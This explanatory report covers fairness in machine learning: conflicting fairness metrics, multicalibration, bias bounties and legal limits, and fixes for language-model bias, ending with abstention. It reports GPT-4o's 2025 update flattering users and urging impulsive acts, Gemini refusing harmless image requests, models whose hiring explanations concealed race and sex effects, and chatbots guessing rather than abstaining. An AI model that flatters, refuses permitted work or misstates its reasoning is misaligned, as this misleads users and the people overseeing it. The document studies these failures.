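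Matching error rates also doesn't establish that a model is fair. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary lenders. One scores people partly on a stand-in for race, such as the language they speak at home, and the other scores them on wealth, which does affect repayment. The two lenders' scores, outcomes and racial gaps are statistically identical, so no test based only on those figures could tell them apart.

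### Why fairness measures conflict

The choice of target matters because a deployer generally can't meet all of them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with a short piece of algebra. Take *n* people with a base rate of *p*, so that *pn* of them are truly positive. A model with false negative rate FNR correctly flags *pn*(1 − FNR) of them. If a share PPV of all its flags are correct (PPV, or positive predictive value, is another name for precision), there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*n* people who are truly negative gives the false positive rate:

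FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
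| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet a blameless person in the first group is four times as likely to get one.

This was the subject of a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data they were arguing about, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high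 for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score for true positives in both groups, and the same average score for true negatives. Call those two averages *x* and *y*. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to:

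p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless the model predicts perfectly (x = 1 and y = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to scores that people assign.

A gap can still be reduced within the limits set by these proofs. A deployer can equalise both error rates and accept different precision. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups above, 89% of flags would be correct in the first group and 67% in the second. A better model can also reduce every kind of error in both groups. The difference in base rates may also be partly a measurement error, as it is when heavier policing inflates one group's arrests, and better labels would then shrink the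 conflict.

The right measure to equalise depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova considers a sentencing policy in which a high-risk rating means a longer sentence. If the rating adds 12 months and the false positive rate is 20% in one group and 5% in another, people who would not have reoffended serve on average 1.8 months longer in the first group than in the second, even if the rating is equally precise for both. The case for equal false positive rates is weaker when a flag brings help instead of punishment, as it does in some supervision programmes for people leaving prison.

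### Finding and correcting many groups in a loop

Correcting scores for men and women separately can still leave the scores wrong for older women. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stronger standard, *multicalibration*, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It requires scores to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, in each of many groups, which may overlap. *Multiaccuracy*, a weaker version, requires only that each group's average score match its average outcome.

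The basic algorithm for either is a loop:

1. Compare the average score with the actual share of positives in every group on the list. For multicalibration, do this separately for each band of scores within each group.
2. Pick a gap larger than the tolerance, and shift the scores of everyone in that group (and band) to close it.
3. Repeat with the new scores until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

The program also has to save its corrections so that it can apply them to new cases in the same order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the original description of the algorithm left this step out.

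Suppose a model gives each of 400 patients a 30% risk of illness. The patients are 100 each of younger men, men over 60, younger women and women over 60. Among the women over 60, 50% are ill, compared with 30% in each of the other groups. If the list contains "women", "over-60s" and "women over 60", the loop finds the largest gap among women over 60 and raises their scores by 20 points. It then stops, because this also corrects the average scores for women and for over-60s.

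If the list contains only "women" and "over-60s", the loop raises the women's scores, which changes the average for over-60s, and it then alternates between correcting the two groups. It settles at about 43% for older women and 37% for younger women and older men. The guarantee covers only the listed groups, and both now pass the check, but the score is still seven points too low for older women and is now seven points too high for younger women and older men, whose scores were accurate before.

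The loop must eventually stop because every correction makes the scores more accurate. Closing a gap of size *d* in a group that makes up a share *w* of all cases lowers the average squared error by *w* × *d*². Closing a 10-point gap in a group that makes up 5% of cases, for example, lowers it by 0.0005. The average squared error of a probability can't exceed 1, so the loop can make at most 2,000 corrections of that size. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) also concludes that multicalibration need not reduce overall accuracy, provided the developer accepts a more complicated model.

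These guarantees require a lot of data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites recent work showing that the number of cases required grows roughly with the cube of the desired precision, so halving the tolerated error takes about eight times as many cases. Adding groups to the list increases the requirement much less, since it grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

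### When multicalibration helps

Ordinary calibration is sometimes enough. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran 40,000 experiments testing multicalibration on models ranging from simple decision trees to language models. Models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too and gained little, while poorly calibrated models gained more. Cases set aside for the correction also can't be used to train the model. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that on some of these tasks, isotonic regression produced better multicalibration than holding back data for a purpose-built algorithm.

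The largest known use of multicalibration is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which the company runs on hundreds of models and which produces over a million corrected predictions a second. Engineers give it features such as age and country instead of a list of groups, because many engineers struggled to say which groups mattered.

MCGrad trains a series of small decision trees to correct the original model's errors, using the features and the model's score as inputs. A tree can therefore learn a correction such as "raise scores between 20% and 30% for users over 50 in Brazil". Because correcting scores for one group of cases can introduce errors in another, MCGrad repeats the process with the corrected scores as the new input. It stops when another round would make predictions worse on a separate set of cases, and keeps the original scores if even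 the first round would do so.

On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, measured over a very large set of possible groups, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. On a short list of groups named in advance, MCGrad's reduction was 54%, barely more than the 51% from an older method that had been given the list. An organisation that knows which groups it cares about may therefore gain little from the automatic search for groups. All of these tests started from logistic regression, a simple model that leaves a lot to correct, which may be one reason the results look better than Hansen and colleagues'.

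Meta also compared MCGrad with Platt scaling on 27 models in live use, and MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them. In a separate evaluation, it improved log loss, a measure of how accurate the probabilities are, on 88.7% of 120 production models. These are overall results, and Tax and colleagues did not report results for each group of users in live service. The figures are therefore good evidence that the method is practical, but weak evidence that it helped people whom the models had served badly.

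Recalibration probably doesn't explain all of the gains. MCGrad often improved the ranking of cases, which Platt scaling can't change, so its trees must have learned something from the features that the original models hadn't captured. A deployer who has only a vendor's scores, without the features, couldn't expect the same improvement.

The safeguard against harm is also imperfect. In a second evaluation, which covered 65 models, log loss rose by at least 1.75% for the worst-affected tenth. The researchers examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes by engineers, such as using training and test data from clearly different populations. A hospital whose patients have changed since it collected its data would face the same mismatch even if nobody had made a mistake.

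### Bias bounties that patch the model

A reported failure can also become a correction directly. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, ask each participant to submit two things: a rule *g* that identifies a group, and a model *h* that does better than the current model *f* on that group. The organiser tests the pair on cases that participants have not seen. If the improvement is large enough, the new model works like this:

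- If a case belongs to group *g*, use the answer from *h*.
- Otherwise, use the answer from *f*.

Outputs stay the same for everyone outside the group, so the overall error rate falls by the group's share of cases multiplied by the drop in the group's error rate. If *h* cuts the error rate from 30% to 20% in a group that makes up 10% of cases, the overall rate falls by one percentage point. If the first model has an overall error rate of 28% and the organiser accepts only submissions that lower it by at least one point, it can accept no more than 28, which also limits what it pays in prizes.

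Groups can overlap, so a new rule for women might undo an earlier improvement for over-60s. After each update, the algorithm checks every group it has already accepted. If results for one have got worse, it adds a rule that sends that group's cases to the earlier version that performed best for them.

Requiring people to submit a better model, rather than just a complaint, separates fixable failures from cases that are hard for any model, such as blurred photographs. It also excludes people who know about a failure but can't build a model. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest software that would train *g* and *h* from examples they submit.

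By the paper's formula, an organiser would need nearly 700 million test cases to be 95% confident that luck won't get a bad submission accepted, given 1,000 submissions and a tolerance of one percentage point. That is a worst-case figure, and a real bounty would have to use far fewer cases and accept a weaker guarantee.

The researchers tried a simplified version with 83 students at the University of Pennsylvania. One of the most successful teams started with a model that had an error rate of 28.0%. Its first two submissions, a new model for men and another for women, in effect replaced the whole of this weak model and cut the error rate to 17.0%. Its next 13 submissions, which covered narrower groups such as estate agents and office clerks, cut it to 16.7%.

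*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial, in which 45 student teams worked to improve predictions of people's incomes. The trial began with a much better model, and there was little left to gain. The organisers accepted 20 updates to the shared model, and its final error was about 0.01% lower than that of the best single team's model. The approach seems most useful where a model is clearly bad for some group and someone already has a better one for that group. For instance, a hospital could keep a vendor's model for adults and send children's cases to a model built for children.

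A bias bounty cannot correct a model's errors on a group if the test data misrepresent that group or if nobody recorded the features needed to improve its predictions. Companies may also have little reason to act on what participants find, and *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports concerns that a company running its own bounty has a conflict of interest.

### Levelling down

The coin toss in the lending example makes group A worse off and leaves group B's approvals unchanged. With a threshold of 650, the lender would approve 850 of every 1,000 people in group A who would repay. With the coin toss, it approves 750 and also lends to more people who will default. In Hardt and colleagues' credit data, equalised odds made it slightly harder in every racial group for people who would have repaid to get a loan.

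If a cancer-screening model misses 10% of cancers in one group and 20% in another, making it miss 20% in both closes the gap, but more people die. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell call this *levelling down* in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that many fairness methods close gaps by harming the better-served group, or everyone, although the field exists to help people who have been badly served. They also find that researchers rarely report the measurements needed to justify such harm.

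Hardt and colleagues respond that equalised odds gives a lender a reason to collect better data, because it can't profit fully from accurate scores for one group until its scores are accurate for all of them. They recommend post-processing only when better data and features are no longer an option. The incentive argument is reasonable where the lender bears most of the burden, but in the example, 100 creditworthy people in every 1,000 lose their loans while the lender decides whether to invest.

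Minimising the error of the worst-served group avoids the problem. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that this never leaves any group worse off than equalising error across groups would. If the best equal solution gives every group an error rate of 15%, minimising the worst group's error gives every group a rate of at most 15%.

Lowering one group's results is easier to defend when another group gains from it. A care programme with 100 places can't admit more Black patients without admitting fewer White ones, but it does more good if the patients it adds are sicker than those they replace. Comparing each group's error rates before and after a change shows whether another group gained or one group only lost. This applies even to a change that treats everyone alike, such as raising a single threshold.

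### Knowing the group, and being allowed to use it

Using a separate threshold for each group requires knowing the person's group for every decision, whereas a retrained model can work without that information. Many organisations have no record of race or disability. In the EU, organisations that collect such data to correct bias must delete it afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold that depends on each new applicant's ethnicity.

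*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* gets around this by estimating each person's group from the other inputs. It found that decisions were fairer when those estimates were calibrated first. But some people will be placed in the wrong group and given its threshold. A company that infers race to treat people differently may also face the same legal objections as one that asks people their race.

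In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress passed the ban after government employment offices had for years ranked applicants on an aptitude test against others of their own race. The ban covers recalibrating a model's scores by race or sex as well as setting separate thresholds, and probably also a bounty rule that sends women's applications to a different model.

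An employer whose screening tool fails the four-fifths rule therefore can't lower the cutoff score just for the group that does worse. It can change what the test measures, or choose a different model before anyone is scored, as pymetrics tried to do. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so a US bank that used the race-specific thresholds in Hardt and colleagues' calculation would very likely break the law.

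Group thresholds are more acceptable in medicine when there is a biological reason for them. Doctors have long diagnosed anaemia at a lower haemoglobin level in women than in men, and a hospital can set a model's threshold by sex or age for the same kind of reason. Using race is more contentious, because race is a poor guide to an individual's biology and may be a proxy for differences in past care.

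## Repairing language models and chatbots

A chatbot produces text, so it usually has no score or threshold to adjust. Its developer can instead change the instructions it receives, the requests that reach it, the facts supplied with a question, or the model itself. A business that rents a model through a developer's interface can usually change all of these but the model itself, though some vendors also let customers train a copy.

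| Repair | What changes | Time to act | What it tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Standing instructions | Hours | Unrelated conversations; may fail in new contexts |
| Filter or reroute | Which requests reach the model | Minutes to switch off a feature, weeks to build a good filter | Harmless requests that it catches |
| Rollback | The whole model | About a day | The update's improvements |
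| Retrieval | Facts supplied with each question | Days to weeks | Answers for which the search finds the wrong passage |
| Internal edit | The model's activations as it runs | Days to weeks | General ability and related concepts |
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | Weeks | Skills and groups missing from the examples |

The times for prompts and rollbacks come from OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o. The others are rough estimates.

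### Prompts and rollbacks: the GPT-4o update

A *system prompt* is text containing a developer's instructions, placed before every conversation and usually hidden from the user. The model receives it as part of its input, so a revised prompt takes effect without any training. OpenAI used one as a stopgap in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter its users. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

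OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of its April update. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, the developer scores them on several measures, and the model learns to produce more of the answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

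For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.3 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main measure counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer wins 0.75 to 0.54, but lowering that share to 60% makes the flattering answer win 0.66 to 0.60.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. The company also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results, and it launched the update.

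The trial with users was a poor check for flattery. Participants in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments rated flattering answers as better, so a model that flatters people should do well in any test of whether they like the model. OpenAI was relying partly on users' approval, a flawed measure, both to train the model and to test it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

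Rolling back an update restores a model whose behaviour is already familiar, which makes it safer than a hurried new fix. It also discards the update's improvements, including any repairs to older faults. A business customer can roll back only if the vendor still offers the old version.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability and invented facts can block a launch even when user trials look good. The company also said it would add a test for flattery, give expert testers' impressions more weight, sometimes offer early versions to volunteers, and publish known limitations even for small updates. It made these commitments within days of the rollback, before it could know how well they would work.

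### Filters and Gemini's images of people

A filter is a separate program that checks each request before it reaches the model, or each answer before it reaches the user. It can block the request or redirect it, for example by referring a voter to the election authority's website.

When the target is rare, even an accurate filter catches mostly harmless requests. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million requests are about how to vote. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly catches 1% of the rest will divert 9,500 voting questions and 99,900 other requests. Filters can also be biased. Hofmann and colleagues cite several studies in which language software mistook African American English for hate speech.

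The most drastic way to filter a model's output is to switch a feature off, as Google did in February 2024. Three weeks earlier, its Gemini chatbot had begun making pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users found it produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to depict white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people and published an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

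Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when users asked for football players or someone walking a dog. Google had earlier made a similar choice by showing more women in image searches for "CEO". This time the tuning also affected requests that clearly should not have produced a range. Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse to create images of any group, and promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

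The correction was reasonable for requests that left ethnicity open, such as "a doctor", but wrong when the user had specified ethnicity ("a white veterinarian with a dog") or the historical subject largely determined it (a Viking). A team that tested only open requests would have seen more varied pictures and concluded that the repair worked.

### Supplying current facts

If a chatbot's facts are missing or out of date, its developer can use *retrieval*, in which software searches a trusted collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the user's question. Once the system is running, the developer can correct a fact in minutes by editing a document. But retrieval does little to reduce flattery or prejudice, and it fails when the search picks the wrong passage. Voting rules are a hard case because they differ by place and change often. If someone in Portland, Oregon, asks about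 registering to vote and the search returns the rules for Portland, Maine, the chatbot will give a wrong answer that cites an official source.

Prompts, filters and retrieval operate outside the model, so a customer who rents the model may not get the repairs the developer made to its own chatbot.

### Hiring decisions: anti-bias prompts and internal edits

Telling a model not to discriminate is easy, and it works in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined whether it still works in more realistic hiring tests. They took real CVs from information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked language models whether to interview the person. They tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of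 fairness principles, and averaged the results.

When the models received only a CV and an instruction, the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. For the open model Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking models to reason first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

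The racial gaps all favoured Black candidates over white ones, and the gaps by sex favoured women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of its culture caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference. But in Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 test, models mostly favoured white-associated names. The two studies used different models and tasks, so an employer can't tell from either which group another hiring tool will favour. An employer that assumes the direction of the bias and writes an instruction to counteract it could make the bias worse.

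A recruiter could not have detected this bias from the models' written reasoning alone. Researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The edit has four steps:

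1. Run the model on invented scenarios that differ in the person's race or sex, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result, which gives a direction *u* along which the two groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. When the model processes a real CV, move each activation *v* to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

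If white-associated names average 5 along the direction and Black-associated names average 1, the midpoint is 3. The edit moves activations at 5.5 and 0.8 both to 3 and leaves everything unrelated to that direction unchanged.

In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked when the CV had no name and the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network, which deleting names would not remove. The colleges included Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory.

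Moving activations to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit that moved activations to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

This is good evidence that the edit can remove a known bias better than instructions can, at least for the two races and two sexes tested. However, the tests did not include detailed job descriptions. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface can't apply it.

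### What internal edits leave behind

A model can treat groups equally in a test and still carry information about race that can change its decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studied models whose approval rates were fair across 1,500 paired prompts. Pushing the activations along a race-associated direction reversed some decisions in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, but mostly made Llama 3.1's output incoherent. This intervention is artificial, but Karvonen and Marks' results show that ordinary text about an employer can also bring out a bias that a simpler test missed.

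Completely removing a concept such as gender from a language model is difficult. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested ways of switching the gender represented inside Llama 2, then trained a small classifier to recover the original gender from the altered activations. The classifier was right 78.1% of the time on the untouched model and 89% to 99% of the time after the simpler edits, so those edits had made the original gender easier to detect. A stronger edit lowered this to 63.3%, but it also reduced a classifier's accuracy at recovering the person's profession, which a hiring tool needs, by 6.7 points.

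A steered model can also remove the targeted group from a biased sentence but keep the insult. In a small test, *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) gave a steered Gemma-3 model the sentence "Boys are careless", and the model produced "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility."

### Dialect prejudice and fine-tuning

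*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on examples of the answers its developer wants. The changes become part of the model, so they also reach customers who use the developer interface. But fine-tuning can also change behaviour unintentionally. In Tjuatja and Neubig's comparison, chat training raised the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 9.9 to 13.9 per word.

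Fine-tuning can also fix only the visible part of a problem. In several experiments, including the trial experiment with African American English, Hofmann and colleagues had models judge speakers from their words alone, with no mention of race. The models matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose a death sentence for 27.7% of dialect speakers, compared with 22.8% of standard English speakers.

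Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human ratings, with GPT-3.5, which was, to see how such training affects this prejudice. They used a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive) to score the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with a group.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Asked about the writer of a text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

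The first change is statistically significant and the second is not. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but more prejudiced against its speakers. GPT-3.5 may differ from GPT-3 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Hofmann and colleagues do offer the plausible explanation that common sets of rated answers contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike. The scoring may add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, often score standard English higher.

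The prejudice persists in newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. Each pair expressed the same thing in both dialects. When the models rated the tweets separately, they rated the standard English version more favorably, mostly by small to moderate amounts. When they rated both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. A tool that ranks job applicants makes similar side-by-side comparisons.

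In Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side ratings, naming the dialect made the bias worse in two of the three models. By contrast, Hofmann and colleagues found that models speak well of African Americans when asked about them directly. The results probably differ because developers have put more effort into training models to avoid insulting a racial group than a way of writing.

Kondapally and colleagues tried to repair Llama 3.1 by fine-tuning it to give both tweets in a pair the rating it had originally given the standard English one. When the model rated the tweets separately, fine-tuning narrowed the gap between their ratings on about half of the 12 traits and widened it on others. When the model rated them side by side, fine-tuning narrowed the gap on four traits and widened it on eight. Instructions to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but their effect varied from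 run to run.

Activation steering has done better on a related problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models favored standard English continuations even when the writer had used African American English. A writing assistant with this tendency would gradually replace the user's voice. The researchers averaged the difference in activations across 7,000 pairs of texts and added it to the four layers that most affected the tendency. This improved the match with the writer's dialect about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included prompting and fine-tuning. The study tested only how models continued texts and classified sentiment, so it doesn't show that steering makes them judge dialect speakers more fairly.

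### Political slant

A developer has to decide how to measure political neutrality before fine-tuning a model towards it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

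GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for political bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, including those about recipes and computer code, showed political bias. If 2% of answers concerned politics, up to one in 200 political answers could be biased.

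The grader was GPT-5 itself, so the test could miss any slant the grader shared with the models it judged. OpenAI also excluded answers that used web search, although the choice of sources can obviously introduce slant.

Results on Anthropic's even-handedness test, which uses matched requests from opposing sides, also depend on the grader. For *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts. GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4, which had received the lowest published score. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic has acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias.

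Outside researchers Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instead asked American users, who saw most models as leaning left. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall teaches, a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. But users' approval is an unreliable target, as OpenAI learned from GPT-4o. When one party is wrong about a fact, the answer that both sides find most neutral may be less accurate.

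### Testing again after the fix

*Regression testing* means rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing has got worse. Muse and colleagues applied CASPER, their program for finding groups of similar tasks that an update has made harder, to four updates of a software agent that fixes bugs:

| Update | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt with a less rigid command format | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |
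| Reworded prompt about submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Switch from Devstral to Kimi K2 | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Switch from Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |

The first update was a large improvement overall, but the agent did worse on a fifth of the groups. The second changed little except the instructions for finishing a task, and it lowered the success rate by almost six points.

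Some of the declines are probably due to chance. Muse and colleagues counted a group as worse if its failure rate rose at all, and many groups contained only five or six tasks. A group also couldn't improve if the old version had solved every task in it. CASPER ranked which groups to retest first, using one to four tasks run from each group. Its ranking did 8% to 49% better than a random order on a measure of how early the groups that had got worse appeared. The experiments covered only bug fixing, so they don't show how well CASPER would detect a new bias.

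The same approach suits a bias repair if the tests include cases where the old behaviour was right. For a hiring model, a team could rerun the CV pairs that exposed the problem, then test new pairs with real company descriptions and strict selection rules, and finally test clearly strong and clearly weak candidates to check that the model can still tell them apart. The team would need about 140 answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of noticing that its success rate on one kind of task has dropped from 95% to 85%. If the team rents the model, it should repeat the tests whenever the vendor releases an update, because a prompt written for the old version may not work on the new one.

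## Abstention, human review and withdrawal

When repairs do not fix a failure, or are not ready in time, an organisation can stop the model from deciding the cases it tends to get wrong. *Abstention* means the model declines to answer, or passes the case to someone else, when it is likely to be wrong.

### When to abstain

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957 and 1970. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost *c*, and let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the model should answer only when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, or:

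p ≥ 1 − c

If each number plate the car park's camera misreads costs £50 to put right and a staff check costs £5, then *c* is 0.1 and the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. At 80%, answering would cost £10 on average, twice the price of a check.

In the car park's test, the system misread 100 of 1,000 plates, including 35 of the 50 photographed on wet nights. If the system read every plate, its mistakes would cost £5,000. Having staff read the 50 wet-night plates instead would cost £250. If they made no mistakes, the remaining 65 misreadings would cost £3,250, for a total of £3,500.

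That calculation uses a measured error rate for wet nights. Most abstaining systems instead use the model's own confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong. If glare makes the software misread a plate but it reports 95% confidence, it will still answer under Chow's rule.

### Why confidence fails where it is most needed

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested how abstention affects different groups, using five datasets with known shortcuts, including Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They trained models in the ordinary way and gradually raised the confidence a model needed to answer. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-served group improved little or fell.

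On MultiNLI, when the models answered only the half of the cases they were most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell as abstentions rose. Jones and colleagues calculated that the worst group would have done substantially better than it did under the real systems if a system had given the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions without regard to group.

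The shortcut explains this. One of the five tasks was to detect fluid around the lung, and the shortcut there, as with collapsed lungs, is the chest tube used in treatment. A model that relies on the tube tends to be confident that an untreated patient is healthy, because it has learned to associate a missing tube strongly with a healthy lung. Suppose 100 patients have fluid and no tube. The model correctly finds fluid in 40 of them, 10 confidently, and calls the other 60 healthy, 45 confidently. Its accuracy is 40%. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, it answers 55 cases and gets 10 right, so its accuracy falls to 18%.

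Abstention helped every group when Jones and colleagues started from models trained with group DRO, which were already about equally accurate across groups. So a team should close the accuracy gap between groups before adding abstention. Abhin Shah and colleagues found in 2022 that models predicting a quantity, like classifiers, can make worse predictions for a minority group as they abstain more.

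When a failure is already known, a fixed rule is safer than relying on the model's confidence. The car park can send every plate photographed on a wet night to staff, whatever the software reports. The rule must cover a group of cases that someone can recognise before the model answers. The hospital therefore can't use "patients with fluid and no tube", because the fluid is what it wants to find. It could use "no tube" instead, but radiologists would then have to read many more healthy scans.

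### Language models that guess

Chatbots could abstain by saying they don't know, but many guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, which has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law and health. Models answer without web search or other tools, and another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

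The firm's "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions that a model got right:

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

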